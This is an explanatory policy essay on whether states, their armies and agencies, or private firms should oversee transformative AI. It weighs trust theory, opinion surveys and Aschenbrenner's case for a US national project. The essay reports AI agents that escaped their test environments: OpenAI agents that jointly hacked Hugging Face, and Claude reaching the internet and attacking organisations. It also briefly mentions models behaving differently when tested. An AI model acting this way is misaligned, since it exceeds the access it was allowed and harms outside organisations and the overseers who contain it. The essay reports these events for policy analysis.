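# Can governments be trusted to oversee transformative AI?

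## The proposal to put advanced AI under the state

A few private companies, mostly in the United States, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some writers and officials expect these systems to become decisive for military and economic power, and conclude that governments should supervise the work closely or take it over. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, sided with them on 30 November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Sceptics answer that armed forces and intelligence agencies are the most likely to take charge, and that they work in secret and few outsiders can check them. The central question is whether countries' existing institutions can judge well how such a technology should develop, and whether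 they would use it for the people they govern.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy, science and military power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as skilled humans at essentially all cognitive work. Because the first term is defined by effects and the second by ability, a system could meet one definition without the other. A system that matched skilled people at everything might change little for some years if firms and armies were slow to adopt it, while a narrower system that excelled at breaking into computers could upset the military balance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect no such gap, and compare the arrival of AI that outdoes people at most cognitive tasks with the Industrial Revolution. The US government has since added another term, "Super Intelligence", which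 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology did not change with the name.

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its time. Overseeing such a company requires the power to see what it does, judge it and make it change course. An institute that can examine a model but cannot delay its release does not have oversight, and neither does a ministry that can ban a model but has no one able to test it.

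### Regulator, customer, owner

People who call for "government control" of AI often don't specify what the government would do. It could regulate private companies, buy from them and work with them, or own or command AI development itself.

A regulator leaves AI development in private hands and sets limits on it, as the European Union does under its AI Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Citizens rely on a regulator to notice danger and act on it, even though the companies it oversees know more about their products than it does. When a regulator fails, it usually does too little or obstructs something harmless, and in both cases the technology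 stays with the companies.

A state that acts as customer and partner buys models, shares expertise or helps to guard what the companies have built. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Under this arrangement, the public has to trust an interested party to be honest. A defence ministry that depends on a model has a reason to overlook its faults, and the company has a reason to accept the ministry's terms if it depends on the contract.

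The most far-reaching proposal is a national project, in which a government directs AI development itself by buying the companies, contracting with them or merging them under state command. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the United States might do this without buying any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence, and the president can control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the project used these powers to take most of the advanced computing hardware, no one outside it could train a frontier model. She adds that it is disputed whether the Act could be used this way, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

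A national project requires trust in the state's restraint, because the body best placed to detect misuse of the technology is also the one best placed to commit it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, but she wants it to have response plans for emergencies that include internal power grabs, the theft of a model, and the arrival of an adversary's AGI.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley concerned with extinction risk from AI, rate the same choice by the dangers it carries. Their comparison sets a "Light-Touch" world, in which companies develop AI with little state intervention, against a US national project that races for control of AI worldwide:

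| Danger | Light-Touch | US national project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People lose control of the AI | High | High |
| Terrorists or other malicious users misuse it | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Mid | High |
| Lasting bad government, such as a stable global dictatorship | Mid | High |

These ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt to frontier development, and nobody has measured any of them. Still, the pattern is plausible. When one government holds a dangerous model, fewer people can get hold of it, so misuse by outsiders falls, but the government itself could do more harm. State ownership does not by itself reduce the danger that worries Barnett and Scher most, which is loss of control.

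### From open source to the Manhattan Project

The argument predates OpenAI and Anthropic. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was advocating government regulation of AGI by 2002. A few years later, in *Open Source AI*, he reasoned that powerful government and corporate leaders would control the resources for superhuman AI. This made them the agents of all humanity "whether they like it or not", and agents are prone to serve themselves. His remedy was to publish the design. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear secrets. He argued that an elite has reason not to use a nuclear bomb, because doing so destroys productive capacity and undermines the elite's legitimacy, but that it could gain power by using AI selfishly without losing any production.

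Hibbard asked how anyone could enforce safety constraints on AI "if not by the force of government". He expected democratic governments, which he thought had more technological resources than any other institution, to win the race to build AI. So far that forecast has been wrong, since private companies make the leading models of 2026.

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were building an open-source AGI system, worried more about the people in charge. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they asked whether a select group should develop AGI in a "top-secret installation." They doubted that secrecy would protect anyone, because outsiders can subvert the group's leaders or use force against the group, and members can defect for money or power. They granted that terrorists might copy an open design, and said neither approach was a panacea.

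They also thought that governments were unlikely to stop AGI. Their argument depended on an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would make human-level AI look near to the public and to policymakers. Before that moment, they argued, no rule could separate AGI research from ordinary useful software. Afterwards, the benefits would be too obvious to give up, and rival countries would continue the work even if one country banned it. This is a reason to doubt that governments will ban AGI, but not to doubt that they will get involved. If anything, it suggests that a state that has grasped the value of AGI will want it for itself.

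In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government-led AGI project. On 19 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations, quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted the US to have AGI before China did, whereas Hibbard wanted the state involved so that someone would hold the builders to account, and a government could achieve either aim without the other.

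In 2026 governments had a more immediate reason to step in. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports. The companies had meant to keep these AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, inside test environments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and on 29 September he and leaders of five other companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's most forward-looking line: "Over time, it may make sense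 to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This leaves room for regulation but falls far short of asking the state to take over.

### Who oversees frontier AI at the end of 2026

In the United States, the companies work under that accord, and a White House task force follows up on it. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and aim for a board-level review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this weakness among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. In the European Union, the AI Office,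 part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Since August 2023, China's Cyberspace Administration, which answers to the Communist Party's leadership, has required generative AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register.

Of the three Western arrangements, only the European one gives a public authority legal power over every part of oversight: seeing, judging and compelling. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it could first enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In practice, the Office sees less than the law suggests. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told reporters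 in Lisbon in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### Why "government" is not one thing

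The bodies that make up a state differ in what they can see of a developer and in whom they answer to. The table shows the usual arrangement in a democracy, though details vary by country.

| Body | What it can see | To whom it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | Testimony, and the documents it can demand | Voters |
| Court | The evidence that the parties to a case bring | The law, and higher courts on appeal |
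| Safety regulator | What companies report and what statute lets it inspect | Ministers or the legislature, with review by courts |
| Army | The systems it buys or runs, and the forces of its rivals | Its chain of command, up to the head of government |
| Intelligence agency | Foreign secrets, and whatever else its legal powers cover | The head of government, and in the US also committees of Congress that meet largely behind closed doors |

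The House of Commons committee built its proposals on these differences. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the decisions, with power to pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. A legislature can also bring out information that a company is unlikely to volunteer in a filing to its regulator. At the committee's hearings, former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns.

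Other bodies combine tasks that the committee would keep apart. The US Department of Justice announced an AI task force on 5 November 2026. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, describes a group that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and advises on legislation to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can compel evidence that a testing institute would never obtain, but they usually act after the harm has occurred. The prosecutors on this task force also work for an administration that wants the industry to grow.

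The role a state chooses also determines which of its institutions matter most. If it regulates AI, these are the safety regulator, the courts that review the regulator's decisions and the legislature that defined its powers. A national project would probably shift the work to the army and the intelligence agencies, because they already have secure sites, staff with security clearances and budgets for secret contracts. A citizen with good reason to trust the first group would still need separate reasons to trust the second.

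## Trust, trustworthiness and what opinion surveys measure

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three parts, in which A trusts B to do X. A citizen may trust the US Army to guard a data centre, for example, but not to decide what the models inside it are used for. People arguing publicly about AI often don't specify what they would or wouldn't trust the government to do.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the American political theorist Russell Hardin argued that A trusts B when A thinks B has a reason to take A's interests seriously, usually because B wants their relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest" because B's own interest includes A's. Coinciding interests aren't enough. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, but each would want that no matter who was in the other car.

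By this standard most citizens cannot trust their government, and Hardin accepted that conclusion. They don't know the officials and can't tell whether those officials have any reason to care about them. At most, they can expect an institution to keep behaving as it has in the past. That expectation is weakest when the institution takes on a new task, and no government has yet overseen transformative AI.

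The British philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to the usual response to low trust, which is to try to raise it. In her BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust* (2002), and in later talks, she argued that people should aim for well-placed trust, which means trusting those who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't. A publicity campaign that made people trust a dishonest agency would leave them worse off. O'Neill was also wary of polls, because people who tell a pollster they distrust an institution often go on relying on it.

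### Trustworthiness, confidence and legitimacy

Trust is a person's attitude towards someone they rely on, whereas trustworthiness means that the person relied on is in fact competent, suitably motivated and answerable for the task. Election officials, for example, can be more or less trustworthy than the public believes. Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, 34% of US adults trusted government certifications of the results a great deal or quite a bit, 33% trusted them moderately and 32% had little or no trust in them, according to AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. KSL's *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* explains that local and state officials certify the results. Whether these officials are trustworthy depends on whether they certify an accurate count, so either the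 third of the public that doubts them or the third that trusts them most could be mistaken.

Confidence is an expectation about what someone will do, and it doesn't require believing that they mean well. A dissident may be entirely confident that the secret police will find her if she publishes a pamphlet, but she doesn't trust them, and she fears them partly because they are efficient. Similarly, a person can be confident that an intelligence agency would run a powerful AI system skilfully and still oppose letting it do so.

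Legitimacy is the right to decide for others. In June 2026, only 9% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, the lowest figure among the 17 institutions in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). An AI law passed by that Congress would still bind every frontier developer in the country. Those developers' engineers understand the models far better than most members of Congress, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. Showing that the state has the right to take over AI development therefore doesn't show that it would do the job well.

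### Competence, purpose and accountability

The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) that people judge someone's trustworthiness by their ability, benevolence and integrity. Citizens can rarely judge the integrity of a government official they don't know, but they can more easily find out who could dismiss, prosecute or overrule that official. A workable test for public bodies therefore has three parts, each applied to a particular task.

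*Competence* is the ability to do the task. A body that oversees a frontier developer needs people who can evaluate a model, recognise a misleading test result and understand what the company's engineers tell them. Skill at other work is of little help. For example, an army that can move a division across an ocean may have no one who can tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

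*Purpose* concerns whether the body's aims fit those of the people who rely on it. Hardin's encapsulated interest belongs here, since an official who wants to be re-elected has a reason to care what voters want. Incentives can affect the outcome even when officials mean well. A procurement officer who wants a model delivered by spring, for example, has a reason to hurry the safety review.

*Accountability* requires that, if the body fails the people who rely on it, someone outside can discover the failure and someone has the power to impose a consequence or put things right. An agency that investigates itself in private may meet neither condition.

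Strength in one part of trustworthiness does not make up for weakness in another. A skilled agency with the wrong aims is more dangerous than a clumsy one with the same aims, and a well-meaning agency without technical staff may approve whatever a developer sends it. Accountability matters most when outsiders cannot easily judge an agency's competence and aims, because it gives officials a reason to behave well even when nobody can be sure of their motives.

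### Institutions built on distrust

One tradition in political thought relies almost entirely on accountability. The Scottish philosopher David Hume stated its principle in his 1741 essay "Of the Independency of Parliament". He wrote that anyone designing a system of government should suppose every man "a knave", pursuing only his private interest. Hume didn't think everyone was a knave, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He explained this by how people behave in groups. A private person usually cares about his honour and what others think of him, but a member of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves the party, and soon learns to ignore its opponents' complaints.

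James Madison applied this reasoning to the United States in *Federalist* No. 51, one of the essays published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the new constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Since they aren't, the constitution must first let the government control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. He considered elections the main control, but he thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" as well. He wanted each branch of government to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. A senator who wants to protect the Senate's powers will resist a president who oversteps, even if that senator cares little about liberty.

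The Swiss economist Bruno Frey criticised this tradition in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), arguing that rules which treat people as untrustworthy can weaken their willingness to act well of their own accord. O'Neill similarly thought that constant targets and audits in Britain's public services distorted the work of professionals and did little to restore trust. This objection is stronger against petty supervision than against courts or elections. It has some force for AI, because a testing institute depends on skilled people who could earn more elsewhere and stay partly because they believe in the work.

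"Trust the government" can therefore mean trusting the officials in office or trusting the checks on them. A citizen who thinks the president is dishonest might still accept a national project if courts and Congress could stop its abuses. Another might accept it only because he admires the president, and would no longer have that reason once the president left office. The common claim that American checks have held for over 200 years is about the checks, not the honesty of current officials.

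### How Americans judge their government

The longest-running American survey question on trust mixes the two. Since 1958 pollsters have asked how much of the time people can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), published by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, reports that in September 2025, 2% of Americans answered "just about always" and 15% "most of the time". The combined share was 17%, down from 73% in 1958 and 77% in 1964. Respondents have to decide for themselves who "the government" is and what it is supposed to be doing.

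Other pollsters recorded new lows in 2026. A Fox News poll of 1,002 people, taken from 12 to 15 June, put trust in the federal government at 25%, down from 32% in 2025 and the lowest in that series, according to The Daily Beast. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported in October that a Gallup survey of 1,000 adults, taken from 1 to 17 September, had found record lows for trust in the government's handling of both domestic and international problems, and for trust in each of its three branches. Trust in local and state government was higher in the same survey, at 67% and 55%, according to *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026).

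Much of the change in these figures follows elections. In May 2024, under President Biden, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans gave one of the two trusting answers to Pew's question. By September 2025, under President Trump, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* reports an even larger swing in trust in the executive branch, which rose by 83 percentage points among Republicans in a year. In September 2025, 92% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats trusted it. The competence of federal agencies can't have changed that much in a year, let alone in opposite directions for the two parties.

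Partisans reacted less strongly in the past. In the 1970s, an average of 49% of people who supported the party out of power still trusted the executive branch, compared with 7% in the 2020s. Gallup interprets this to mean that Americans once trusted the institutions themselves and now trust them only when their own party is in control. On that reading, their answers now reflect their views of the officials rather than, in Madison's terms, the checks on them. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*, which draws on Washington University surveys from May 2025 to March 2026, finds that trust also varies with where people live and how financially secure they feel. Trust can also fall within the president's own party. In the Fox News poll, 63% of Republicans said they did not trust the government, up from 48% a year earlier.

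Americans also have more confidence in some of the institutions that might oversee or build AI than in others. In June 2026, Gallup asked 1,001 adults by telephone how much confidence they had in each institution. The table gives the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot". Each party figure is the sum of two rounded numbers, so it may be off by a point. The margin of error is four points for the whole sample and larger for the party figures.

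| Institution | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The military | 61 | 88 | 61 | 42 |
| The presidency | 27 | 74 | 20 | 4 |
| The Supreme Court | 27 | 52 | 26 | 12 |
| Large technology companies | 20 | 29 | 19 | 13 |
| Congress | 9 | 14 | 11 | 4 |

The military comes first in every column, but this offers only limited support for a national project under the Department of Defense. Gallup did not ask what people were confident that the military would do, and most of them were presumably thinking of defending the country. Gallup also left the intelligence agencies off its list, so the survey doesn't show whether the public has similar confidence in them.

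Small changes in wording can greatly affect survey results. In September 2025, 49% of Americans told Gallup that they had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the judicial branch. Nine months later, 27% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the Supreme Court. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but "a fair amount" is also an easier answer to give than "quite a lot", and the judicial branch includes many courts besides the Supreme Court.

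People often view single agencies more warmly than "the government". Pew's *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) found that Americans rate eight of 12 federal agencies more favourably than unfavourably, with the National Park Service, the National Weather Service and the Postal Service doing especially well. Fewer agencies seem to be considered trustworthy. The Liberal Patriot's *How Can Government Serve the People When So Few Trust It?* cites YouGov data from early 2026 in which only the National Park Service (57%) and NASA (52%) were called trustworthy by most Americans. One plausible reason for the popularity of parks, weather forecasts and mail is that people can check the results for themselves, whereas very few could tell whether a government evaluation of an AI model was any good.

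Some recent polls touch on the separate parts of trustworthiness. On competence, Chalfant's *Fewer say US federal government improves their lives, poll finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup that Washington was effective at making people's lives better fell to 43%, from 51% a year earlier. On purpose, 89% told Gallup that government corruption was widespread, compared with between 72% and 79% from 2010 to 2025, according to Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026). On accountability, 46% told AP-NORC they were extremely or very concerned that the federal government would tamper directly with election outcomes. Elections are voters' main way to punish a government that fails them, so this worry concerns a central part of Madison's scheme.

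### Who people trust with AI

Pew asked about AI directly in a survey of 25 countries in 2025. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April, and 3,605 Americans in late March. Respondents rated four possible regulators (the United States, China, the European Union and the country they lived in) by how far they trusted each to regulate AI effectively. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, give the median across countries, meaning the middle figure when all 25 are put in order:

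| Regulator | Trust (a lot or some) | Distrust (not much or none) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Americans were almost evenly split on whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively; 44% did and 47% did not. Trust also differed by party, at 54% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats.

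The word "effectively" makes this mainly a question about competence, but respondents don't seem to have based their answers on regulators' skills. Poushter and colleagues found that people who liked the EU, the United States or China overall were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI, and that people who were enthusiastic about AI were more likely to trust their own country to do so. The European figure also predates the European Commission's enforcement powers by more than a year, so respondents could not have judged how the Commission used them.

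Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) found the most trust in India, where 89% of people trusted their country to regulate AI, including 71% who trusted it a lot. Only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI. In Greece, 22% trusted their country. These answers are evidence of how Indians and Greeks regard their governments, but poor evidence of whether either government could evaluate a frontier model.

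Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a lower figure for the United States. According to the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the countries surveyed, which averaged 54%. The 13-point gap from Pew's result could come from differences in the sample, date, answer options or wording. A person may think the US government can regulate AI effectively but doubt that it would do so responsibly, in which case they doubt the government's purpose.

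An older survey came closer to asking who should build and control advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported on interviews with 2,000 US adults in June 2018. They asked separately about the military, intelligence agencies, universities and individual companies, and distinguished between developing AI and managing it. Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers and the military as developers, with about half expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in each, and the least in Facebook. They generally had more confidence in non-governmental organisations than in governmental ones to manage AI.

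Those answers predate ChatGPT by more than four years. Since then, Gallup has recorded a fall in general confidence in the military, from 74% in 2018 to 61% in 2026, and in large technology companies, from 32% in 2020 to 20%. Neither Gallup question mentions AI. The Pew question does, but it is about whole countries as regulators, so the answers don't show whether a person wants a civilian safety agency or a secret military project. Neither survey covers the most important choice for a national project, which is whether an army, a civilian agency or a company should command the most capable models.

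### What trust surveys can show

Surveys are good evidence of consent. If most people oppose a policy or distrust the body that carries it out, an elected government has a political problem whether or not the public is right. A national AI project would also need consent beyond the voters of one country. People in Germany or Kenya would live with the consequences of an American project but could not vote its leaders out. In the median country Pew surveyed, more adults distrusted the United States on AI than trusted it.

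Trust may also affect whether people accept rules that burden them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning advanced AI systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. The paper also reviews earlier research in which people with more trust in government were more willing to accept environmental taxes and regulations.

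The 2023 survey measured trust and policy preferences at the same time, so it can't show that one caused the other. It also dates from the Biden presidency, and different people trust the government now, so the link that Bullock and colleagues found might no longer hold. According to AP-NORC, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

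These swings may be a bigger problem than the low average for a government that wants to run AI development for a decade. A project that depended on the goodwill of the president's supporters would have to win over a different half of the country each time the presidency changed party. The government would also have to justify the project partly with claims about what rival states were building, which ordinary citizens can't verify. KSL reports that about six in ten US adults trust federal information on foreign affairs only a little or not at all.

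A survey cannot establish whether an agency deserves trust, because respondents don't know how many model evaluators it employs, what its staff advise ministers in private or whether its internal investigators are competent. Finding out takes audits, court records, inspections and the history of what the agency did when no one was watching. A poll can at most suggest where to look, for example when people who deal with an agency directly think much worse of it than everyone else does.

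### Where distrust is dangerous to admit

The problem is worse in states that punish criticism. Surveys in China that ask people directly about the Communist Party routinely find support above 90%. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) tested whether such answers were honest by using list experiments, which let people express a sensitive opinion without revealing it to the interviewer.

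In a list experiment, researchers divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many of them it agrees with. The other group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the party, and also reports only a number. Because chance alone decided who saw which list, the difference between the averages estimates how many people agree with the sensitive statement:

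share who agree = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages were 2.6 and 2.0, the estimate would be 60%. A person's answer doesn't reveal which items on the list they agree with, unless they agree with all of them or none.

Between 50% and 70% of respondents supported the party when asked through a list, compared with more than 90% when asked directly. Carter, Carter and Schick regard the lower range as an upper limit, because some people may have been afraid to answer honestly even through a list. A good deal of the support could still be sincere, but citizens who sincerely support the party have formed their views under censorship, which hides many of the failures that would help them judge it. Even their honest answers are therefore weak evidence of whether the party is trustworthy.

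In a freer country, holding a government to account can reduce trust in it. In October 1972, 53% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time. Over the next two years, journalists, prosecutors, courts and Congress uncovered the Watergate scandal, in which President Richard Nixon and his aides tried to conceal their part in a campaign of political spying. In August 1974, these checks on the government forced Nixon to resign for abusing his office. By that December, trust had fallen to 36%, though a worsening economy probably contributed.

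## The argument for relying on existing institutions

The best-known argument for a national project relies on the checks on American government, whoever holds office. Leopold Aschenbrenner published it in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on an OpenAI team that studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and says the company dismissed him that spring after he sent its board a memo about security. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will need the US government in charge, "regardless of the Administration". Aschenbrenner didn't number his reasons, but they come down to five premises:

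1. Superintelligence will be a power comparable to a weapon of mass destruction.
2. No private chief executive or company board should command such a power.
3. Only a state can protect it from other states' spies.
4. Only a state can decide, in a crisis, how much speed to give up for safety.
5. The constitution, courts and norms that restrain the American state have survived centuries of tests, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

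He also makes some large concessions. He calls his main claim descriptive: he is mostly predicting that the state will take charge, and one heading is "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He expects the government to be late and clumsy, and is "not confident" that its project would handle a crisis competently. In a footnote he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because the Manhattan Project's leaders had kept information from Congress. The state could take charge as he predicts even if his premises are poor reasons for wanting it to.

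### A weapon or an industrial input

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to automate AI research and then compress a century of technical progress into a few years. He thinks that by the early 2030s the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete and a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore considers AGI "more like nukes than the internet".

Electricity complicates the comparison between advanced AI and nuclear weapons. No modern army can fight without electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project to develop it. A nuclear bomb is a weapon as soon as someone assembles it, whereas electricity becomes militarily useful only in combination with other things, such as radar sets and tank factories. Advanced AI might work the same way if an army has to add its own data, tools and plans before a model is useful. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points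 to another difference. A nuclear weapon does its harm when a leader launches it, but much of the harm from AI would come from malicious people using a model after a company has released it to the public, a step that has no nuclear equivalent.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Aschenbrenner's argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, and no army had adapted them for the purpose. Unlike electricity, they carried out the attack themselves. Still, attacking one software platform is far from making an arsenal obsolete, and that part of the premise remains a forecast. *The AI guys meet national security*, a critical reply to the essay, considers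 it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence won't arrive by 2030. It also questions why someone who expects an unrecognisable world should still worry mainly about China. Aschenbrenner would answer that the danger lies in the transition, while states still exist and still have armies.

### Who should be in command

To defend the second premise, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and wouldn't need employees' help because AI would already be doing most of their work. People with very different politics share his conclusion. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) also calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants to take it away from "oligarchs".

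The nuclear comparison is a problem here too because, as Gibbons explains, the US president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in polls most Americans say they are uncomfortable with the present arrangement. If superintelligence came under the same rules, control would pass from one individual to another.

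Voters choose the US president, Congress can remove him, and his orders pass through officers who may refuse unlawful ones. These restraints do little during a nuclear launch, which can be over in minutes. They could do more in AI development, because many decisions there take weeks or months. A court or committee would have time to act if it knew what was happening.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised a different difficulty. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but the company refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon said it could not allow a private company to dictate how it used such tools in a national security emergency. The Pentagon, as a customer, was making the same claim as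 Aschenbrenner's second premise. MeriTalk reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic. Days later, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work.

Someone who believes in democracy could object to Anthropic's chief executive deciding what the army may do and still be relieved that somebody refused. In principle, Congress should settle this by changing the law. Until it does, a company's refusal may be the only obstacle, and a national project would remove that obstacle.

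### Keeping the weights from spies

Aschenbrenner thinks the third premise is nearly enough on its own to justify a government project. A model's weights are a file, so a spy who copies them has the finished product. He says a private company probably couldn't stop China's intelligence service if stealing the weights were its first priority. The state could vet and monitor researchers, move them into rooms built for secret work, restrict their freedom to leave and guard the data centres.

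Several writers suspect the thefts have already begun. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, Wiblin finds it "entirely possible" that China is stealing model weights. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The public evidence is weaker than these statements suggest, though successful espionage usually leaves little evidence.

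One case reached the courts in October 2026, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* notes that he did not say a state was behind it.

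Governments also lose secrets, as they did to Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that securing a national project "wouldn't be easy". Merging the companies would also let a single well-placed traitor steal the best work of all of them. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, adds that control of nuclear weapons depended on control of scarce physical materials, uranium and plutonium. But anyone who steals a model can copy it without limit, and rivals can learn methods from published papers and by reverse-engineering products. On this view, even excellent security would only delay rivals. Aschenbrenner could accept that, since he thinks a delay of months may be decisive.

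The premise shows that companies need the state's help with security, not that the state needs to run them. Wiblin suggests a law that would stop companies from training more powerful models until they had fixed their security. Intelligence agencies could help them do this while the companies kept control of their research.

### Slowing down in a crisis

The fourth premise concerns a decision Aschenbrenner expects someone to face within a few years. In the scenario, tests of a new system give ambiguous results, and its developers want to delay the next training run by three months to find out why. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. A company would have neither these reports nor any way to make its competitors wait. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow, and wants a chain of command that could "spend some of our lead" on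 safety.

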